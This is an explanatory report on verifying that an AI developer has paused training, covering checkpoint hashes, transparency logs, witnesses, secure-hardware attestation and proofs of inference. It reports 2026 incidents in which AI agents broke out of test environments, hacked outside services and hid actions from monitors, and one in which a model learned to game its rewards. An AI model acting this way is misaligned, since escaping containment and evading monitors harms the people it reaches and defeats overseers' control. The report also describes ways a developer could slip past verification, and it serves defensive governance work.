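# Weight snapshots, checkpoint hashes and proof-of-learning as evidence that an AI model has not been trained further

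## What a paused developer would have to prove

A training pause is a period in which an AI developer stops some or all of the computation that makes its models more capable. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced pauses, and the public had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. A developer could provide more evidence by keeping a fingerprint of its model files from the day the pause began, a sealed copy held by a third party, or a log of the training behind any later model. The value of these records depends on what the developer is claiming, and "we have paused" can mean at least five different things.

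### Weights, checkpoints and training steps

For practical purposes, a large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which it learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. In each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error in its outputs, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. In symbols, w′ = w − η·g, where w is the list of weights before the step, g is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each weight), η is a small number that sets the size of the change, and w′ is the new list. A large training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

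Most pauses in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the batch consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, and each step makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Engineers call a task, with its tools and scoring rule, an environment.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Resuming a run exactly where it stopped requires the whole training state, which includes the weights, the position in the data and the running averages of past gradients that most training programs keep. Someone who has only the weights can still train them further, but the averages start again from zero and the result differs somewhat from what the original run would have produced. In this report, "snapshot" means the checkpoint that a paused developer declares and commits to when the pause begins.

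Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a return to an earlier checkpoint. In February, engineers training Mythos Preview noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards. It had begun to write notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and add many caveats to its answers. The engineers discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. The model's history therefore includes training that was discarded for a legitimate reason, and outsiders would not know about it if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

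The files themselves would not reveal that a developer had kept training a model. Training changes the values of the weights but usually not their number, so a checkpoint stays the same size after another week of training. Training a copy leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer can keep displaying an untouched snapshot while training the copy on other machines. Deletion is no easier to prove, because a developer can wipe a drive in front of witnesses and still have a second copy elsewhere. File dates don't help either, because whoever controls the computer can set them.

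The buildings provide only a little more evidence. Large runs need many specialised chips, which leave a physical footprint, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring such chips. But he also observed that permitted and forbidden training require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A data centre that keeps serving customers and running small experiments during a pause is still busy, so an outside observer cannot tell which work has stopped.

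Shavit's paper also supplies two terms used throughout the literature on this subject. The prover is the party that makes a claim about its own computation, here the paused developer, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Shavit had governments in mind as verifiers, either overseeing domestic companies or checking one another's compliance with an agreement, but a rival company or an independent evaluator could also fill the role. He assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", which will break the rules if it gains by doing so and can still appear compliant. That assumption is sensible for a pause, because a company that broke its word openly would be caught without a verifier.

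A company that pauses a training run to repair its own security does not need to prove it has paused, because it has its own reasons to do the work properly. Proof matters when rivals slow down in reliance on each other's promises, since each stands to lose if the other cheats. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between pacing within one company, which is a matter of internal decisions, and pacing across the field, which it says should be "legible and verifiable". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists verification technology among seven areas for government action, with the aim of making agreements possible between parties that distrust each other.

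### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. The halt had already ended, but the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its then unreleased model Astra, said that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

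Neither post gives the start or end date of the two weeks. Because OpenAI announced the halt after the fact, outsiders did not know to ask for a dated snapshot on its first day.

Anthropic's pause became public on 31 August. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and one of the company's responses was to pause "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". By the time of Anthropic's post, most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitoring tool. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the second such disclosure by a leading laboratory, after OpenAI's halt. The pause covered only a class of tasks, and Anthropic's wording does not rule out that the same models kept training in lower-risk environments.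 If they did, their weights could have changed every day of the pause.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI said in a statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it paused frontier training on 20 September, after a model exploited a network misconfiguration to get out of its closed environment, and resumed on 1 October. Coverage at the time, such as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed a different set of incidents. Some runs may have stopped on the 20th and the rest later, but the two accounts are not enough to tell.

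The gap is five days in a pause that lasted eleven by OpenAI's count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Five days can matter, because Mythos Preview learned habits in three days of training that Anthropic thought were worth discarding the work to remove. The end of the pause was no more visible from outside than its start. OpenAI announced it 22 days after training had restarted, along with *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

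What outside evidence came with all this? For the pauses themselves, the two OpenAI posts and the Anthropic post offer none. They contain no fingerprint of any frozen weights, and they name no outside party that confirmed a run had stopped. Outsiders did look at neighbouring matters:

- A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That concerns the release of a model, and the official was passing on what the company had said.
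- METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
- Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. Its subject was the security incidents, and the post does not extend it to the pause.

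OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, again lists pauses of internal training among the company's tools and says that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review or oversee its determinations. Their review could make a pause better considered, but both bodies belong to the OpenAI organisation, so a rival or a government would still be relying on OpenAI's word that the run had stopped.

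None of this suggests that the companies misreported anything. They were explaining security decisions to the public, and nobody had set them a standard of proof.

### Five claims

The claims below run from the easiest to document to the hardest. The numbers stay fixed in everything that follows.

1. This file existed at time t.
2. The model in use today is that file.
3. Later weights came only from declared training.
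4. No other training took place.
5. The developer's best system is no more capable than before.

Claim (1) is about a file and a date. A developer can support it by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The claim could be true of a file of random numbers or a model two years out of date, so by itself it provides almost no evidence that training has paused.

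Claim (2) connects the file to the answers that a running model gives, which people can observe. Its scope depends on what "in use" covers. The 2026 pauses mostly concerned models that were not yet available to customers, so a proof about the public product would not have covered those models. A verifier interested in those pauses would also need claim (2) for the models that a company runs internally.

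Claim (3) is necessary because real pauses are partial and temporary. After 28 August, OpenAI was openly training on its largest run again, so nobody would expect a September checkpoint to match one from July. The developer would instead have to show where the new weights came from, using a record that leads from the snapshot to the new checkpoint through declared training and no other training. The declaration must specify exactly which training it covers. In September, OpenAI described what it had paused as "certain frontier training", which is too vague for a verifier to tell whether a given run was inside the pause.

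Claim (4) covers any training the developer has not shown to anyone. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its snapshot and keeps serving that exact file to customers, but also copies the file to a second cluster and trains the copy for two more weeks. Claims (1) and (2) are true, and so is claim (3) for every set of weights the verifier has seen, but claim (4) is false. The coming sections call this an undeclared branch, meaning unrecorded further training on a copy of the snapshot. If the developer later wants to sell the resulting weights, it has to present them with a forged training history, which makes claim (3) harder to defend too. If it only uses the branch privately, for instance to help with its own research, it may never have to present a history.

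A company that says it has paused is making claim (4), usually in a restricted form. OpenAI's August statement, for example, amounts to "no reinforcement learning on these models for two weeks". A restricted pause is easier to keep but may be harder to check, because the verifier has to tell forbidden training from permitted training on the same machines. Under a total halt, any training would be suspicious. Either version is harder to prove than a claim that some training took place, because the verifier must also assume that the record covers every computation that could have been training.

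Claim (5) is about what people outside the company usually care about most. Neither it nor claim (4) implies the other. A developer may train secretly for a month without improving anything, or may improve its system without training by giving the same weights better tools or more computing time per answer. Claim (5) comes last because it is the hardest to verify. The verifier has to know the developer's best system and how good it was before, but the developer may prefer to show a weaker one. Neither company made this claim in 2026. OpenAI made the much weaker claim that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

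### Honest faults and secret weights

A discrepancy that a verifier finds may be an honest mistake. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its runs had trained on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning, and it traced the accident to several misconfigurations in its own software. If Anthropic had given a verifier the intended settings of those runs in good faith, the declaration would have been false. In the same post, the company reports that when it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than a tenth of the environments in production for various faults.

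Companies may also not know everything that happens on their own machines. Until this summer, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools. The Straits Times reported that one weakness METR and Redwood found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. A developer in that position could sincerely deny something that had happened on its own hardware.

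Even a low error rate makes at least one fault likely in a large archive. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer submits 200 records, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an innocent fault such as a corrupted file, a wrong setting or a missing checkpoint. The chance that at least one record fails inspection is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A verifier who treated every failure as a breach would accuse most honest developers, but excusing every failure would let a dishonest developer pass off signs of covert training as innocent faults. The two sides therefore need to agree before the pause how many faults are tolerable and what the developer must produce when one is found.

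Developers will not hand a verifier all their weights, although that would be the simplest way to resolve many of these doubts. The weights are their product, and anyone who holds them can run the model or train it further. Shavit notes that once a dangerous model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably. He requires that any workable scheme carry no high risk of leaking a developer's weights, data or training settings. The security reasons have grown since he wrote. Anthropic spent part of 2026 cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it regards its Mythos models as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A readable copy held by a verifier would give attackers another target.

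The verifier usually has to work from substitutes for the weights, and a hash is the easiest to produce. A hash reveals practically nothing about the file behind it, so it doesn't show whether that file holds the developer's best model, an older one or noise. To find out, somebody has to run a computation on the weights themselves, under conditions that both sides accept.

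## Hashing checkpoints and logging the hashes in public

A developer can hash a frozen model in under an hour and publish the result in one line of text. SHA-256, a hash function commonly used to sign models, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same 32 bytes.

A hash is useful as evidence if the function that produces it is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but the best general way of finding one for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is out of reach for all the computers on Earth together. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) concluded in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time". For a pause,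 this means that nobody can publish a hash first and build a file to fit it later. Nor can a developer train a model after publishing the hash and then pad the file with filler until it matches, because extending a fragment to fit a fixed hash is infeasible unless the fragment was already known when the hash was made.

### Commitments and salts

A published hash works as a commitment if it is binding and hiding. Binding means the developer cannot later pass off a different file as the one it hashed, which follows from collision resistance. Hiding means nobody can learn the file's contents from the published value, which collision resistance does not guarantee. Anyone who can guess a file can hash the guess and compare. Nobody can feasibly guess a trillion weights, but an outsider who already has a candidate, such as a leaked copy or another company's openly released model, can test whether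 it is the committed file. Short files are much easier to guess. If the settings file of a training run has only a million plausible versions, a laptop can try them all in seconds.

The remedy is a salt r, a random string that the developer puts in front of the file F before hashing. The developer publishes the hash H(r‖F), where ‖ means joining end to end, and keeps r secret until it opens the commitment. With a 32-byte salt, someone testing a guess would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r for each candidate file.

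Two commitments to the same file look unrelated if they use different salts. If a developer posts the plain hash of its snapshot on the first and last days of a pause, anyone can see that the file is the same. If it uses a fresh salt each time, outsiders can't see this until it reveals the salts. It may therefore make sense to salt the settings and data records but not the weights.

### Merkle trees

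If the whole file has a single hash, a verifier has to process all of the file to check any part of it. For a model with one trillion parameters (weights) at 2 bytes each, the file is 2 TB, and few developers would let a verifier read all of it.

A Merkle tree lets the developer open one small piece instead. The developer cuts the file into about 2 million pieces of 1 MB each and hashes each piece. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The developer then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives about a million new hashes, and repeats this until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, is the only value the developer needs to publish. Since log₂(2,000,000) is about 20.9, the tree is about 21 levels deep.

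To prove that a piece belongs to the file, the developer hands over the piece and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the piece, joins the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this up the tree. If the final value equals the published root, the piece was in the file. This inclusion proof contains 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, 672 bytes in total, plus a note of whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The revealed piece holds half a million weights, one two-millionth of the model.

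A few pieces may be easy to guess, such as long runs of zeros, so a careful developer would salt each leaf separately. The whole tree has about 4 million hashes and fits in 128 MB.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that developers of extremely large models hash portions of large files separately so that many processors can work at once. Developers can also compute a root hash, which other documents can use to refer to the model.

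### From a hash to a date

A hash in the developer's own records doesn't reliably show when it was computed, because the developer could have computed it later and backdated it. To establish the date, someone else must have seen the hash at the time.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta set out to make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a document, even if the time-stamping service colluded with its customer. To keep the document private, the customer sends the service only a hash of it. In the simplest scheme, the service adds the time to the hash and signs both. But the customer and the service can then together produce any timestamp they want, as the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* points out.

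Haber and Stornetta's answer was to link the timestamps. In simplified form, the certificate for request number n is

Cₙ = H(hₙ ‖ tₙ ‖ Cₙ₋₁)

where hₙ is the customer's hash, tₙ is the time and Cₙ₋₁ is the previous certificate, which probably belongs to a stranger. Certificate n must be younger than the certificate it contains and older than the next one, which contains it. To slip in a back-dated entry, the service would have to change every later certificate, and other customers already hold those. The company Surety has used these ideas commercially since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

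Checking a chain of N certificates can take N steps. Bayer and his co-authors replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, which cuts this to log₂N steps. They suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, which libraries in many places would keep on microfilm.

Modern transparency logs do much the same online. The best-known design is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify for the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Anyone can inspect the logs and notice a certificate that an authority should not have issued. A log of model hashes would work in the same way. The developer submits its root hash, and the log operator adds it as a new leaf at the end of the log's own Merkle tree. The operator then recomputes the root of that tree and signs it together with the number of entries. (Log engineers call this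 a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with saved weights, so "signed root" is clearer.)

The developer gets back an inclusion proof, like the 672-byte one above, which ties its entry to the signed root. It should insist on this proof rather than accept a promise of inclusion. In Certificate Transparency, browsers accept a signed promise that the operator will include the entry, whereas clients of newer logs check inclusion proofs, as the cryptography engineer Valsorda explains in a comparison of the two. If an operator cannot later back up its promise with a proof, that is evidence that the log is not operating correctly, according to the IETF's draft standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), but it does not give a verifier the date of a snapshot.

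Readers also need a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has not rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries last week and has eight today. If the first four are unchanged, last week's root, R₄, is now the hash of the left half of the tree, and today's root is R₈ = H(R₄‖X), where X is the hash that covers entries five to eight. The operator sends X, and a reader who kept R₄ computes H(R₄‖X) and compares it with R₈. The two would differ if the operator had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

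### Witnesses against a double history

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different readers. Engineers call this a split view. During a pause, an operator colluding with the developer could record a strong model's hash in one log and a weak model's hash in the other, then later present whichever log suited them.

Independent witnesses make it much harder for a log's operator to show different histories to different readers. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log, requests a consistency proof for each new root, and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers should check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. If a verifier requires 10 signatures from a pool of 15 witnesses, two conflicting histories would need 20 signatures in total, so at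 least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

How much one witness adds depends on when it started watching the log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a single witness as enough to prove that a log is append-only. However, a discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, another log project, cautions that without further evidence, a reader has to assume that a given signature is the first that witness made for the log. The signature might reveal nothing about what happened before, but the witness will notice if the operator later removes the entry. A developer that pauses training therefore needs the witnesses' signatures at the start of the pause, because signatures from October cannot prove that an entry was made in September.

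The Transparency.dev post reports 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and the post calls for more independent organisations to run witnesses. It also notes that witnesses do not check the contents of the entries. They would therefore sign a root whether it covered the hash of a frontier model or the hash of an unrelated file.

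### How far the existing tools go

Most of the tools for this already exist for AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. A signing program lists every file in a model with its hash and then signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The list can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (the programs that split text into units for the model).

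The signing tool can also record the signing in the public log of Sigstore, an open-source software-signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training pipeline obtain a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model, and that both the signature and the certificate go into the log. A rogue insider then could not release models under the company's name without leaving a trace.

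Adoption has been mostly among companies and sites that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically as people upload them. A paused developer would be using the tools on weights that nobody outside will download. Nothing in the format prevents that, but a few details matter more than they do for ordinary publishers:

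- A signature does not always come with a log entry. Developers can also sign with their own keys or certificates, and then, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes, the signature file carries only the key or certificate chain. A developer could make such a signature today and claim that it dates from last month.
- The log may not supply the date. The second version of Sigstore's log, announced in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, no longer returns signed timestamps, and clients fetch them from a separate timestamp authority, which may be public or private. A developer that ran its own authority would be vouching for its own clock, so the verifier should have a say in the choice.
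- The developer has to keep its proofs. Sigstore starts a new log periodically and freezes the old one, and it advises users to store the inclusion proof that they receive on upload.
- Somebody has to read the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to get a monitoring tool ready for production use, which would alert people to new signing events under their identity. A verifier could watch a developer's identity in a similar way during a pause.

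Sigstore had not yet added witnessing when it announced the new log in October 2025. Its release notes show that its engineers enabled witnessing in the software on 10 November, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now describes it as an integrated feature.

These tools protect a model's users from tampering by someone between them and the developer. In a pause, the developer itself is under suspicion, and its signature is much weaker evidence that its claims are true. CoSAI's guidance distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash) from claims about provenance (this model came from this process and these inputs), and qualifies both with "as attested by identity A". If a claim is false, CoSAI suggests that consumers trust whoever made it less in future. A developer can't disown a signed statement about how it trained a model, but the statement can still be false.

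The *model-signing 1.1.1* software did not yet support structured provenance claims. Its page describes storing model-card information (a developer's standard description of a model) inside the signature as an idea for the future. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) tried to replace the developer's word with a security chip that binds the weights to the declared code and data. Their proof of concept worked only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

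### What a dated hash proves

The strongest result is that a file contains no training done during the pause if the developer logged its hash before the pause began.

Let t be the date of the log entry, h the logged hash, H the hash function and F the file that the developer now presents. If H(F) = h, then F already existed at time t, because nobody can build a file to fit a hash that is already public. Training after t therefore cannot have affected any weight in F. This holds regardless of how honest the developer is or how many chips it has.

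The result depends on three conditions. The date must be correct, which the linking, the witnesses and the timestamp authority are meant to ensure. Someone the verifier trusts must compute H(F) on the real file, because a developer's own report of a match proves nothing. The hash function must also still resist attack on the day of the check.

If a hash function begins to look weak, the developer can renew the timestamp. If the weakness is a method for finding collisions, the developer has to stamp the file together with its old certificate before anyone can exploit the weakness. For a snapshot, that means keeping all 2 TB and hashing them again with the new function. Haber and Stornetta wrote in their first paper that re-stamping the certificate alone was enough, but they corrected this a year later in their paper with Bayer.

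Logging a hash late leaves part of a pause unverified. A hash logged on 25 September, the later of the two dates given for the start of OpenAI's pause, would rule out any training after that date but would not show whether training took place in the five days before it. For the August halt, a hash published on the day of the announcement would show only that the file existed by 18 August, and the file could include training from any day of the halt.

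### What the entry leaves open

The date in the log shows only that the file existed by then. A snapshot logged on 1 September may have been finished on 31 August or two years earlier. Bayer and colleagues observe that proof that something is recent has to include a report of events nobody could have predicted, as when a kidnapper photographs a hostage with the day's newspaper. A developer can put a headline next to the hash, but this shows only that the note containing them is recent. The weights themselves would have to depend on the unpredictable event, for example through a public random number that set the order of the training data, and a verifier would then have to check the training.

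The log also does not show that the hashed file contains a useful model, since random numbers would get an entry too. The developer could hash fifty different files and wait to see how events turn out before choosing which one to call its snapshot, perhaps the weakest. A signed statement at the start of the pause that names one root as the snapshot would prevent this.

A missing log entry can hurt an honest developer. Suppose a company went back to an older checkpoint during a pause, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but had never logged that checkpoint's hash. The company could no longer prove the checkpoint's age, because a hash logged now gets today's date. The verifier could not tell the checkpoint from one produced by secret training during the pause.

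### When the hash changes without training

A hash identifies a file, while people who talk about a pause usually mean a model. The two come apart in everyday engineering.

The most common case is quantization, in which engineers store each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 2 TB file to roughly 0.5 TB and changes every hash in the tree. Simple rounding involves no training, and anyone with the original file and the recipe can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. But some methods adjust the weights using sample data or train the model further to make up for the lost precision. A matching hash for the 4-bit file also doesn't show that the 16-bit file is unchanged, because different 16-bit files can round to the same 4-bit file.

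Re-sharding, or splitting a model's weights across a different number of files, changes the file hashes but not the weights. Engineers do this to suit the number of machines the model runs on, for example by moving from 64 files to 128. A model signature in the OpenSSF format lists file paths and their hashes, so re-sharding or even renaming the files means they no longer match the signature. A developer could avoid the problem by hashing the weights in a fixed order and number format, regardless of how they are split across files.

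Merging is harder to classify, because an engineer can average two checkpoints weight by weight, w = (w₁ + w₂)/2, and get a new model without any training steps. If the developer logged both parents before the pause, the merged model contains no training from the pause, although its hash is new and it may perform better than either parent. If either parent was trained during the pause, the merged model includes that training. The two sides have to decide in advance whether a pause permits merging.

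An adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original weights frozen, can add new training to a model without changing the hash of its main file. In a common design, the model uses W + BA in place of a large matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 10,000 × 10,000, it holds 100 million weights. With a B of 10,000 × 16 and an A of 16 × 10,000, the adapter holds only 320,000, about 0.3 percent as many. The developer can keep the adapter in a separate file, so the snapshot's hash still matches even though the running model has been trained further. A commitment therefore has to cover everything the system loads, and the verifier must reject any component the commitment doesn't cover. CoSAI suggests that sites which host models do this.

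CoSAI's general rule is that a producer signs a new version after retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantization or any other alteration. More mature users also chain the signatures so that each version points to its parent. This practice makes sense during a pause too. When a hash changes, the developer names the parent and the recipe, and someone with access to both files repeats the conversion. A recipe that includes training steps needs much more checking. If the developer has no recipe, the verifier can still try to measure how much the two files differ.

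### Committing every checkpoint

Several of these problems arise because the developer chooses which files to log. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a stricter rule that would remove this choice, as one of five sample rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. Developers would send at least one independent governing body commitments to all checkpoints and their intermediate training data, but never the contents. They would do the same for the software around a model and everything else that goes into running it.

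The draft covers this rule in a few lines and specifies no protocol for it, but a design in the 1992 paper would suit it. Bayer and colleagues recommend a linked chain where the exact sequence of entries matters, as in a laboratory notebook, and a tree where many parties submit many entries. In their design, a company would chain its own records and send only a summary value to a shared service at regular intervals. For a training run, each new checkpoint's entry would contain the hash of the previous entry, so that the developer could not insert or remove a checkpoint later. Sending a summary every day, even when there was no new checkpoint, would also keep rivals from inferring the pace of training from the log.

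Under such a rule, the older checkpoint in the example above would already have a recorded date. A model that appeared after the pause with no committed ancestors would stand out immediately.

A run that saved 1,000 checkpoints of our trillion-parameter model would produce 32 KB of root hashes and 2,000 TB of weights, and the developer would have to keep the weights for as long as anyone might ask to see them. The verifier can test whether the developer has kept them by checking randomly chosen pieces. If a fraction p of the pieces is missing or damaged, n random checks find at least one bad piece with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks detect a 1 percent fault rate with 95.1 percent probability. For a single checkpoint, those checks would cover 300 MB of weights and about 200 KB of inclusion proofs. The developer would want the verifier to examine this data inside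 a sealed environment on the developer's premises.

In Cankaya's proposed system, a prover that cannot produce a record matching its commitment fails the challenge outright. That rule would be harsh if applied to thousands of old checkpoints, because disks fail. Under the draft, the parties would test the system for typical false alarms and agree on a procedure that ends by attributing each fault to error or malice.

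The rule also depends on the developer obeying it. A company that trains an undeclared branch and commits none of its checkpoints leaves the same log as an honest company. Cankaya's design therefore adds devices that hash the machines' network traffic, so that it does not rely on commitments the developer volunteers.

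## Tying a logged hash to the model in use

Customers see a model's answers but not the weight file that produced them, so a developer could log the hash of its snapshot, serve answers from other weights, and leave the log entry looking the same. Claim (2) therefore needs a link between particular answers and the committed file. The methods for providing this link differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust. The developer can have someone re-run a sample of answers from the committed weights, have a secure chip sign a record of what the machine loaded, or attach a cryptographic proof to each answer.

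Most research on this problem assumes that the cheater wants to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual methods, such as substituting a smaller model, storing weights in fewer bits or skipping layers. A developer that violates a training pause would instead spend more on computation, and its substitute might be the snapshot after a few more weeks of training. That model would probably resemble the original more closely than a cheap replacement would, so it could pass a loose test.

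### Re-running a sample of answers

The verifier collects some answers, preferably through an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't single out its requests. Someone then loads the committed file, checks its hash, enters the same prompts and compares the results. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the re-run also needs the random seed used for the original answer.

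Even an honest developer can fail this test, because computers round as they calculate. If a machine keeps four significant digits, (10,000 + 4) + 4 gives 10,000, since rounding removes each 4, but 10,000 + (4 + 4) gives 10,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of products in an order that depends on the program and on how many requests they handle together, so rounding can change a token in the model's output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a single changed token then changes every later one.

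The developer can avoid this by fixing the order of every operation, which makes the system deterministic but usually slower, or the verifier can accept small differences. Solberg describes one method for the second option, TOPLOC, which hashes features of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) so that a verifier who has the model can check them approximately. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding differences and narrow enough to expose a few weeks of extra training.

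If another model wrote 1 percent of all answers, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of its answers, as with random checks on stored checkpoints. The comparison would still have to detect that the answer came from a different model.

These methods work when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the prompt and the seed. Song notes that a customer of a closed model never has these. In a pause, an inspector on the developer's premises or a third party with a copy of the weights would probably do the re-run. Everyone else has to trust whoever does it, and the inspector has to trust that the machine loaded the file with the matching hash.

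### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip that can report which software it started. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the mechanism. As the machine boots, the chip hashes each piece of software into a running value. In simplified form,

m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

where c is the next piece of software, m is the value so far and m′ is the new value. The chip signs the final value with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer, and the verifier compares it with the value that the approved software should produce. This signed report is called an attestation.

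To support claim (2), the approved software would also have to hash the weights as it loads them and refuse any file other than the snapshot. The hardware for this partly exists. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own attestation and can encrypt its link to the main processor, and Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the company Tinfoil already run private AI services on similar principles. But frontier models are too large for a single TEE, so the verifier has to check many chips and the connections between them. Song objects that the approach ties the verifier to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips. However, Gloria Z reports that Google and Apple mention secure areas on GPUs and TPUs in their designs.

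A valid attestation identifies the software, but someone still has to read its code to find out what it does. Gloria Z gives the example of a chatbot that runs inside an Amazon enclave but sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave. The attestation remains valid. Similarly, a paused developer's server could load the snapshot, report its hash truthfully and forward every prompt to a newer model on another machine. An auditor would have to rule this out by inspecting code that the developer may regard as a trade secret.

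Physical attacks are a more serious weakness here than in ordinary cloud computing because the developer being checked owns the building and can open the machines. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a probe between a processor and its memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation. A developer with such a key could sign a false report that a machine was running the snapshot. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protections.

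The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. It also needs some assurance, perhaps from seals or inspections, that nobody has tampered with the machines. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with TEEs for AI governance.

### What a FlashProve proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model to get answers) lets the verifier do without an inspector or a chip maker. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic had already committed publicly to building a prototype that would "sign" outputs so that people could attribute them to specific weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance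 with "AI pacing requirements".

The developer first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes per model and produces a 6.5 MB commitment for clients to download, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Like a salted hash, the commitment hides the weights and binds the developer to them.

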